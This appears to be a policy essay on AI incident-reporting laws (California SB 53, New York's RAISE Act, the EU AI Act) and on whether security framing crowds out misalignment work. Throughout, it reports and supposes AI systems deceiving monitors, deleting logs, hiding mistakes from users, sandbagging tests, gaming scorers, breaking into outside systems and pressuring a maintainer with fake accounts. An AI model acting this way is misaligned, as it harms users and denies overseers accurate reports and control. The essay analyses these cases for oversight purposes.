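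Reports can also reveal gradual changes that tests before release cannot. A model's performance may drift because its users change or start using it for something new. EMA suggests watching for changes in how often people report problems with a product, which can reveal a manufacturing problem or a new pattern of misuse. For AI, a sudden increase in reports might reveal that a developer had changed a model without announcing it.

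Some drift produces no event that anyone would report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly wrong, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error appears only when someone compares all the predictions with the results. Under US rules, such drift is not in itself a reportable event. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the regulator every three months about changes to a device's training data and the conditions of its use.

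*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should use statistical tests to look for such changes. It cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after release. These tests can detect a decline before patients notice it, but someone must first decide what to measure, so reports remain useful for failures that nobody thought to measure.

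A regulator would also have to decide how to count repeated failures. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one fault that harms many people, or recurs in many deployments of a model, is one incident or many. If an agent deceives its users 900 times, a regulator needs all 900 reports to calculate the ratio, while an engineer looking for the cause may need to treat them as one problem. A database could serve both purposes by keeping each report and linking those about the same model version.

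### Learning from near misses

A regulator that waits for reports of harm can't give early warning of a rare catastrophe. The rule that a signal needs three reports is reasonable for a skin rash but useless for an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. Aviation avoids this problem by collecting reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

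Such a scheme might have collected two observations made before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' forbidden message board in May and again in June. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have been harmed by then, so a system that accepted only harmful incidents would have had no reason to collect them. With a confidential channel, staff could have told an outside body that was under no pressure to finish the test. That body could also have given other developers the kind of warning TWA needed from United. It would have had to read the reports quickly, since the break-in followed within weeks.

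Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. Most official definitions of an AI incident, including those in some laws that require reporting, require harm to have already happened. Sidhu and colleagues cite a CSET proposal to make near-miss reporting mandatory too, but acknowledge that broader reporting requirements would burden both companies and regulators.

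The main difficulty is deciding which events to report. A chatbot's filters may block thousands of dangerous requests a day, and a report on each would overwhelm any agency. A workable limit, based on the rule for medical devices, would be to report only events that would probably cause serious harm if they happened again in ordinary use. That would include an agent's attempt to enter another company's network that failed only because of a lucky configuration, but not a routine refusal.

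The trust that pilots have in NASA may also be hard to reproduce. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign is protecting their own life, whereas a developer that reports a dangerous model may face a lawsuit or lose sales. Bommasani and colleagues accept that reporting works best when reporters and regulators both want to prevent the harm, and suggest protections for those who report. Immunity seems reasonable for an engineer who admits a mistake, but granting it to a company that knowingly released a deceptive agent would remove a reason not to release one.

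### Harms that nobody reports

Concealed misalignment makes user reports unreliable in a way that ordinary under-reporting does not. Suppose two agents each handle a million tasks. The first hides 1,000 mistakes, of which users discover 100, and the second hides 5,000 more skilfully, so users discover only 50. If users report the same share of what they discover, the regulator receives twice as many reports about the first agent, although the second deceives people five times as often. Adjusting for the number of tasks would not correct the error, because both agents handled the same number.

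Finding the hidden mistakes requires checking work that looks correct. A company could compare a random sample of its agent's entries with bank records and report how many it checked and how many were false. Developers and bodies such as AISI could submit test results in the same form. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations would then count as evidence, even though the simulations harmed nobody.

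The database should keep test results separate from reports of harm. Otherwise, a developer that ran 10,000 tests and reported every failure would look worse than one that ran none. Separate records would also preserve the number of trials, so a regulator could estimate a failure rate for similar tasks and not just a ratio.

An unused dangerous capability leaves even less trace. A model that can break into hospital record systems produces no adverse events until someone uses it that way, and even then the hospital may see only an intrusion. Unlike patients, who usually know which medicine they took, victims of an attack seldom know which model helped the attacker. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly described ways to trace problems in products built on their models. NVIDIA's method is to put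 a hidden mark in its models' output, which would help little if the attacker never showed that output to anyone.

Reports of such capabilities would therefore have to come from developers and government testers. They could go into the same system, but regulators would need to handle them faster than complaints about flattery. A regulator can wait for a pattern in complaints, but one well-supported test showing that a model can break into hospital networks is reason enough to warn the hospitals.

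## What do incident-reporting laws already cover?

Three laws require, or soon will require, developers of the most powerful models to report incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. None of them counts a dangerous capability as an incident, so a developer that learns its model can break into hospital networks may have no legal duty to warn anyone. California and New York count one form of misaligned conduct as an incident even before it hurts anyone. The EU asks for more information about capabilities and dispositions, but in a general report on the model, with looser deadlines.

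### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report any "critical safety incident" involving it. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, and a death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
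3. People lose control of the model, and a death or injury results.
4. The model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

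Every category on the list except deception requires actual harm. If a thief copies the parameters of a model that is good at writing exploits, the developer can no longer control who uses that capability, but it doesn't have to report anything until someone is hurt or the damage passes $1 billion. An agent that escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million without injuring anyone would also fall outside the harm-based categories.

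The deception clause is therefore the only one that can apply before harm, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. It applies only if the deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception must also be aimed at the developer, so the clause does not cover an accounting agent that hides its mistakes from customers.

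The exception for evaluations has a sensible purpose, because a developer that had to file a report every time it provoked deception in a test might stop running such tests. But the exception also excludes much of the evidence about deceptive models, however alarming, because that evidence comes from these tests, including the ones OpenAI and Apollo Research used to measure covert actions.

SB 53 also requires developers to disclose some information about the models themselves. When a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Either document could reveal a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it. But both are only summaries, and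 a developer that finds a capability the day after sending one to the state could wait three months to report it in the next.

The law protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the state attorney general that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, even if no incident has occurred. It does less for outside finders. They may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, as anyone may, but the office has to review only the reports that developers send.

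### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. An earlier version set the threshold for incidents at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's four categories almost word for word, so it has the same gaps. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

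The main difference is the deadline. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident. In New York, it will have 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of deception on 1 March and finish investigating on 22 March. The New York report would be due on 4 March. In California, a developer that read "discovering" as "confirming" could wait until 6 April.

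New York's law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to read the reports. Large developers will share the cost of the office, which can add rules, including new reporting requirements.

### The EU's two kinds of report

The AI Act requires the makers of the largest general-purpose models, which it presumes to pose systemic risk, to report serious incidents without undue delay. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

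- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than California's because a single death counts however the system caused it, and unlawful discrimination can count even if it injures nobody. But it still requires an actual result, so it excludes a capability that nobody has used and a tendency to deceive that has not yet done damage.

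Companies may sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must report even if they only have good reason to suspect that their model was involved. The root-cause analysis can come later, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

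The five-day category includes the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage. SB 53 would not require a company to report either unless someone was hurt. But a company could argue that the code doesn't require it to report a theft with no further consequences, because the Act's own list doesn't include cybersecurity breaches and the code gives the Act's definitions priority. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents doesn't resolve this, because it covers only a separate duty for high-risk systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The EU has since postponed its main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

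The code covers capabilities and "propensities" (tendencies in a model's behaviour) in the Model Report, which signatories normally give the Commission's AI Office when they bring a model to market. It lists offensive hacking among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. Its list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, colluding with other AI systems and using capabilities to deceive. The report must contain all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

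Signatories must update the report if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because the model's propensities have changed or a near miss has occurred. They must also normally update it every six months for their most capable models. These updates are the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a report that a model is dangerous, rather than a report that something has happened.

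### The rules in December 2026

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| What triggers an incident report? | Deception of the developer, or one of three kinds of harm | The same | Death, serious harm, disruption of infrastructure or breach of rights |
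| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | Department of Financial Services, with the same exception | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
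| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must a developer report a dangerous capability before harm? | Not as an incident, but risk summaries may cover it | The same | Not as an incident, but the Model Report should cover it |
| Must it report a misaligned disposition before harm? | Only if the model deceives its developer and meets the other conditions | The same | Not as an incident, but the Model Report should cover it |

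The EU could fine a developer with annual sales of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California could fine it $1 million for failing to report an incident. In both states, only large developers face these fines, so a smaller company that trains a big enough model must report incidents but can't be fined if it doesn't.

It is too early to judge the laws by their results. California's first public report, with anonymised and combined information, is due from January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Until then, outsiders cannot count the incident reports because they are secret. The Commission's powers to demand information and order recalls date only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

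### A model that hides what it did

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer is testing an unreleased model on routine programming tasks. The model runs a command it was told not to run, deletes the log entry, and reports to the automatic monitor that it ran nothing. An engineer notices the next day. No one is hurt and there is no damage.

Under California's SB 53, the model has deceived its developer and evaded monitoring. The test was meant to measure programming, not to provoke deception, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. The episode counts as an incident only if it also demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer could argue that a deleted log entry is weak evidence of a risk of 50 deaths. That argument would be weaker if the model could also break into hospital networks, because a model that hides its actions is much more dangerous when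 it can do serious damage. A dangerous capability is not itself an incident under SB 53, but it can help make a deception count as one.

If the developer decides that the risk has increased, it must tell California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. Otherwise, neither state gets an incident report, though the finding may appear in a summary of internal risks. The developer making this decision would also have to explain itself to regulators.

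In the EU, finding misalignment or a dangerous capability in a model is not a serious incident if none of the listed harms has occurred. The AI Act also excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. The developer would describe the finding in the Model Report when it released the model. If it only used the model internally, the AI Office might never learn of the finding. California's summaries of risks from internal use partly fill that gap.

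Small changes to the case produce different results:

| What changes | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The test set out to tempt the model into hiding its actions | Not an incident | Not an incident, but the result belongs in the Model Report |
| The model is already on the market | No change | Still not an incident, but the developer must update its Model Report if the finding undermines its case for accepting the risk |
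| The model deceives a customer, not its developer | Not an incident unless it causes one of the listed harms | An incident only if it causes one of the listed harms |

In every version, the developer decides what the finding means, and no law requires it to warn the model's users. The laws differ in whether the developer reports an event or a tendency of the model. California's form must ask for the date of the incident, which a developer can give for the deletion of a log entry but not for a finding that a model conceals mistakes in 1% of tasks, since that finding describes a tendency. The EU's incident reports have the same limitation, but a developer can state the rate in a Model Report. The deception clause in the state laws combines the two, since it requires an event but counts it only for what it reveals about the model.

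### Should developers have to report near misses?

SB 53 would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold, under amendments described in a 2025 California Assembly analysis. By September, according to a later Assembly analysis, lawmakers had merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk" and limited some kinds of incident to those that caused harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

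Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks narrowing it was a mistake. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations. His office released next steps towards mandatory standards two months later. The yearly review that SB 53 requires will not by itself extend the law to attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because it covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers but not the definition of an incident.

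Supporters of a narrow reporting duty can reasonably worry that reports of every near miss would overwhelm a small government office. Sidhu and colleagues note that automatic monitors produce many alerts that people must check, and that this work increases as AI systems grow.

One reason for a broader duty is that evidence can be lost. The EU code warns that information about the causes of an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of the harm. Signatories therefore promise to keep relevant records before anything serious happens. They don't have to report each near miss separately, but a report on a serious incident should include any related pattern of near misses. This compromise is reasonable for common, minor failures, but not for a rare catastrophe, because the report would come too late.

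Requiring developers to always report a short list of events would mostly resolve both objections. The list could include the theft of a model's parameters, an unauthorised attack on another organisation's systems, and any attempt by a model to deceive its monitors outside a test designed to provoke such deception. These events should be rare enough for an office to read every report. The developer would not first have to decide whether the event made a catastrophe more likely, which is the question it has the most reason to answer in its own favour. New York's new office could probably add these events by writing rules, but California would have to change the definition in its statute.

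## Does treating AI risk as a security problem crowd out misalignment?

In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, which raised a worry that misalignment gets less attention once officials treat AI as a security problem. Security specialists usually think about attackers, but there is no attacker when an agent hides its mistakes from an honest employer. Rescorla describes a convention in which AI safety covers misbehaviour on ordinary input and AI security covers misbehaviour that someone provokes on purpose. He adds that the line can be blurry, but most misalignment falls on the safety side.

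The worry combines three claims: that security language changes which risks officials name, that it moves money and staff, and that it changes how people understand misalignment. Each could be true without the others.

### Which risks officials name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute (AISI) at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study. In all of them a person misuses a model. The government also announced a new team on criminal misuse. The release does not mention misalignment.

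Kyle did raise the subject ten days later. In a statement to Parliament (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)) and a letter to the chair of a Commons committee (Kyle, 2025), he cited a scientific report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects. He also said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Not all critics of the new name were concerned about misalignment. AI Now, a research institute that often criticises the technology industry, objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and to the use of AI in national security.

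Misalignment is harder to find in the American documents. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' AI systems, which leaves out an American model that learned in ordinary training to deceive its users.

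In March 2026 a presentation by NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed the centre's five areas of focus:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

None of the five areas is explicitly about misalignment, though secure deployment could include some work on it. The list is good evidence that misalignment is a low official priority in the United States. It is weaker evidence that security language is the reason, because three of the five areas are about adoption and competition. The centre's new name did not contain the word "security", and Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Commercial aims may have done more than security to displace misalignment.

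Later name changes are even less informative. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the international network of AI safety institutes now has a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it.

### Money, staff and publications

The British institute's grants do not suggest that its renaming moved money away from misalignment. AISI launched a £5 million fund for AI security research, with up to £200,000 for each project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it opened a larger fund for alignment research, offering up to £1 million for each project, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. DIGIT reported that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced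 challenges of our time".

By February 2026 the alignment fund had grown to £27 million, more than five times the security fund, and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The British state's share is smaller than that total, because £5.6 million came from OpenAI, and Microsoft and others also contributed. The government promised a second round in the same announcement, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Without another round, the fund will look more like a single large payment than a lasting commitment.

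The American centre, CAISI, has had little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of $15 million, including part of a government loan, and reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the next financial year. The stated purposes were faster innovation, global adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. So even if Congress approves the increase, much of it may go to work unrelated to security or misalignment.

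Even with little money, a small centre can employ the right people. Transformer notes that CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. But CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its tests of AI models, as the administration told it to in June 2026. It had previously reported on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST lists guidance on the statistics of model testing and a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release, both subjects that matter for measuring misalignment. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican, asks for publication to resume. A footnote in his letter cites a Wall Street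 Journal report whose headline connects the White House's tighter control of the centre with growing "National-Security Concerns" (Budd, 2026).

If those concerns caused the halt, they stopped reports on hacking along with everything else, rather than favouring one topic over another. The halt is still worse for the users of a deceptive agent than for the likely targets of hacking, because secrecy helps those users much less.

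### An attack during a test

The third claim, about how people understand misalignment, is the hardest to test with budgets. A better test is what investigators do when a misaligned model causes a security incident.

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), models took unauthorised actions against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI published an incident report and then improved its isolation and monitoring, as any security team would. It also investigated why the model had behaved this way (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

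In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

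Better isolation would have protected the next maintainer without revealing any of this. The AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the model's disposition as well as the containment failure, which is good evidence that security work need not narrow people's understanding. But unlike most organisations, AISI employs alignment researchers.

By contrast, OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face break-in fits the third claim, although a deadline or carelessness would also explain it. The company patched the flaws its agents had used to cheat, then resumed training. Staff handled the agents' tendency to cheat as though it were a set of software flaws. CSIS criticises the company for not addressing the warning signs in the design of the training and tests.

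A smaller sign is that some observers judge the institutes by counting vulnerabilities. Transformer compares them by how many vulnerabilities developers credit to each, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise AISI for finding dozens. Such a count rises with each new jailbreak, but it is not obvious how it would include a finding that a new model deceives its users twice as often as the old one.

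### When the threshold measures hacking

Under the June 2026 executive order, a model counts as "covered" based only on its hacking ability, and no agency is clearly responsible for the risk of deception. Suppose two models pass the threshold with the same score, but one attacks systems outside its task in 1 of every 1,000 runs and the other in 100. The order would still put both in the same category.

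A reasonable defence of such a threshold is that agencies can't test every model thoroughly, and a misaligned model that is also good at hacking can do far more damage than one that isn't. Officials could use the hacking score to choose which models' dispositions to test. Nobody outside can check whether they do, because the benchmark is classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

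The threshold also depends on the model's disposition, because a model that recognised the test could stay below the threshold by deliberately performing badly. An agency therefore needs some evidence about a model's honesty before it can trust a low score for hacking.

Companies may also spend their testing budgets on whatever the government measures. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns that the voluntary framework could become a standard of care, the level of caution courts expect of a responsible company. A developer would then have a legal reason to test for hacking, but no similar reason to test whether its accounting agent lies.

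AISI has no such threshold to guide its work. It has no legal power to demand models either, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it relies on developers to cooperate. Relying on them could discourage it from publishing embarrassing findings about misalignment, though it did publish its study of Mythos 5.

### Securitisation theory

Political scientists have a theory about what happens when leaders describe a problem as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In the process they call securitisation, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take emergency measures outside the normal rules. Wæver was wary of securitisation and generally preferred to return issues to ordinary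 politics, where people can argue about them openly.

Jinghan Zeng applied securitization theory to AI in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). Zeng argued that China's central government used security language to mobilise local governments, companies, academics and the public behind its AI plans, but that this could undermine some of the plans' aims. In Zeng's account, security language attracts resources, as its defenders say, but those resources go to goals the leaders already had.

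The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 fits the theory quite closely. Officials cited a national security threat and acted within hours, without an interagency review. The people handling the issue also changed. Transformer reports that CAISI, the government's main technical office for these models, was only peripherally involved, while senior White House and Treasury figures competed to influence the decision. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

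The government responded much more mildly to misalignment. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. Officials had used emergency powers over a disputed jailbreak, but asked only for promises after agents had broken into a real company. This contrast is the best American evidence that a security approach favours threats with a human attacker, though it rests on only two cases. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic in June, and the criticism it received then may have made it more cautious by September.

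In the theory, the threat need not be a human enemy. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde included environmental threats. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of them had misaligned systems in mind and were trying to make misalignment a security issue.

### What a security approach can offer

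People who want governments to take misalignment seriously have reasons to welcome security language. The Trump administration began by revoking its predecessor's AI policies and removing what it saw as barriers to development. McDermott describes the June order as a turn towards more government involvement, and an argument about cybersecurity brought about that turn. In Britain, the alignment fund warns of implications for "global safety and security". Officials who care about security may pay for alignment research if they believe it protects the country.

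Security specialists also have habits that are useful against misalignment, even when there is no attacker. They assume that some defence will fail, pay people to attack their own systems, and don't take a supplier's word that a product is safe. According to Rescorla, current best practice for AI agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do, whether or not anyone is trying to provoke it.

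Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, developed this idea in an October 2026 essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He proposed treating a model like an insider risk, a security term for the danger posed by employees and others who already have access. He says a company should give the model an identity, limit its permissions, record what it does and keep the controls outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. He also wants models to show their reasoning, but warns that the reasoning may not be faithful. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the advice "Trust the model the least" and lists seven rules in all.

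Unlike the usual picture of an outside attacker, the comparison treats the model itself as a possible threat. It would help with the accounting agent, because limiting the agent's access reduces the damage from its mistakes, whatever their cause. Nadella has a commercial interest in the proposal, since Microsoft sells software for managing this kind of access, but the advice is still sensible.

Still, Nadella introduces his proposal by "Setting aside the hard problem of alignment". He gives two reasons to distrust an insider: it may make mistakes or be compromised. But a misaligned model may neither make mistakes nor be compromised. For example, the agent that rewrote its tests carried out its plan successfully, and nobody had tampered with it. The comparison helps if companies adopt Nadella's controls and also demand better-aligned models. But if they decide that the controls are enough,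 they will have crowded out misalignment, even though they talk about it constantly.

The comparison with employees also fails when a company runs many copies of one model. If one employee in 500 would steal from the company, about two in a staff of 1,000 would, and their colleagues might report them. A thousand copies of a model share the same training, so if one would steal, the rest may too. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

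### Yudkowsky and Pope on the security mindset

Alignment researchers disagree about whether the habits of computer security help them understand alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks the field can't succeed without those habits. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) distinguishes the two attitudes in its title. An engineer with ordinary paranoia imagines particular attacks and blocks each one, for example by guarding the file that holds users' passwords. An engineer with a security mindset tries to depend on fewer assumptions, for example by storing only a scrambled form of each password, so that a thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords.

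Yudkowsky thinks this matters even without a human attacker. A powerful AI system searches through a huge number of actions for the ones that score best, and the search may find strange cases that its designers overlooked. A small gap between what the designers wanted and what they rewarded can then have large effects. He has also argued that developers shouldn't build a system that would try to harm them and then rely on stopping it. On that view, Nadella's controls are useful as a last defence, but relying on them is a poor plan.

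In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a response to a podcast interview, machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope argues that the security mindset misleads people about machine learning because intuitions from other fields predict its patterns badly. Neural networks do tolerate disruption better than most security software. Engineers often switch off random parts of a network during training, which tends to improve the finished model, whereas deleting random lines from an encryption program would break it.

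Pope's other main objection is that computer security is hard because intelligent people are looking for flaws, whereas alignment has no such opponent unless training has already gone wrong and produced one. Anyone who assumes a hostile model from the start is therefore assuming the failure that alignment is supposed to prevent.

Much of the disagreement is about how the failures that remain after training are distributed. After OpenAI trained its models against scheming, they still took covert actions in a small share of simulated tests. If those failures are random, most will be minor, and further training may reduce them. If the model misbehaves mainly when it predicts that nobody will notice, the low average failure rate is misleading, because the failures will be concentrated where they do the most harm.

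Later experiments give both Pope and Yudkowsky some support. Anthropic's training on ethical advice improved a model's behaviour in very different situations, which is the kind of forgiving result Pope would expect. But OpenAI's agents tried to work out how to fool their test's scorer, which looked much like an attacker searching for a flaw. Their training had sometimes rewarded cheating, so Pope could reply that they behaved this way because training had gone wrong. Yudkowsky's habits are probably most useful for designing scorers, monitors and test environments, where a model's search for high scores can exploit any gap. They are a less reliable guide to what a model will learn from a given set of examples.

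### How to measure crowding out

Misalignment is crowded out if it gets less attention than it would have without the security approach. A fall in its share of a budget doesn't prove this. Suppose an institute spends £30 million of its £100 million budget on misalignment, then adopts a security mission and receives £300 million, of which it spends £45 million on misalignment. The share has fallen from 30% to 15%, but misalignment gets £15 million more. Misalignment has been crowded out only if the institute would otherwise have spent more than £45 million on it.

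| Measure | Sign of crowding out | Evidence by December 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and budgets | Spending on misalignment falls, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would | Britain's alignment fund is over five times its security fund | Companies supplied part of the money, and one round may not lead to another |
| Staff | Alignment researchers leave or move to work on misuse | The US centre has lost two directors, but their departures say little about its topics | Job titles may not reflect the work |
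| Published evaluations | Tests of hacking continue while tests of disposition stop | AISI publishes both, and the US centre publishes neither | Secret work looks the same as no work |
| Reportable categories | Laws and reporting forms cover hacking but not deception | The US order measures hacking, while California, New York and the EU cover some misalignment | A category may exist that nobody uses |

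By these measures, the British evidence is mostly against crowding out. The American evidence is consistent with it, but a tiny budget, commercial priorities and the halt in publication could each produce the same result. Vendors' disclosure policies mostly favour familiar security problems, but this is also weak evidence of crowding out, because vendors may never have accepted reports of misalignment.

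A comparison between countries would be more informative. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. Researchers could record what each organisation spent and published before and after 2025, and see whether those that adopted a security mission changed more than the others. Two people should classify each publication separately, because many cases are ambiguous. For example, the study of Mythos 5 concerns a supply-chain attack, so a careless reader would classify it as cybersecurity. A simple rule would be to ask whether the problem would remain if every user were honest. The problem in the Mythos 5 study would remain, so the study belongs under misalignment.

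The US centre could contribute to such a count without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish how many models it tested each year, how many of its tests measured hacking, and how many measured deception or unauthorised action, without releasing the results.
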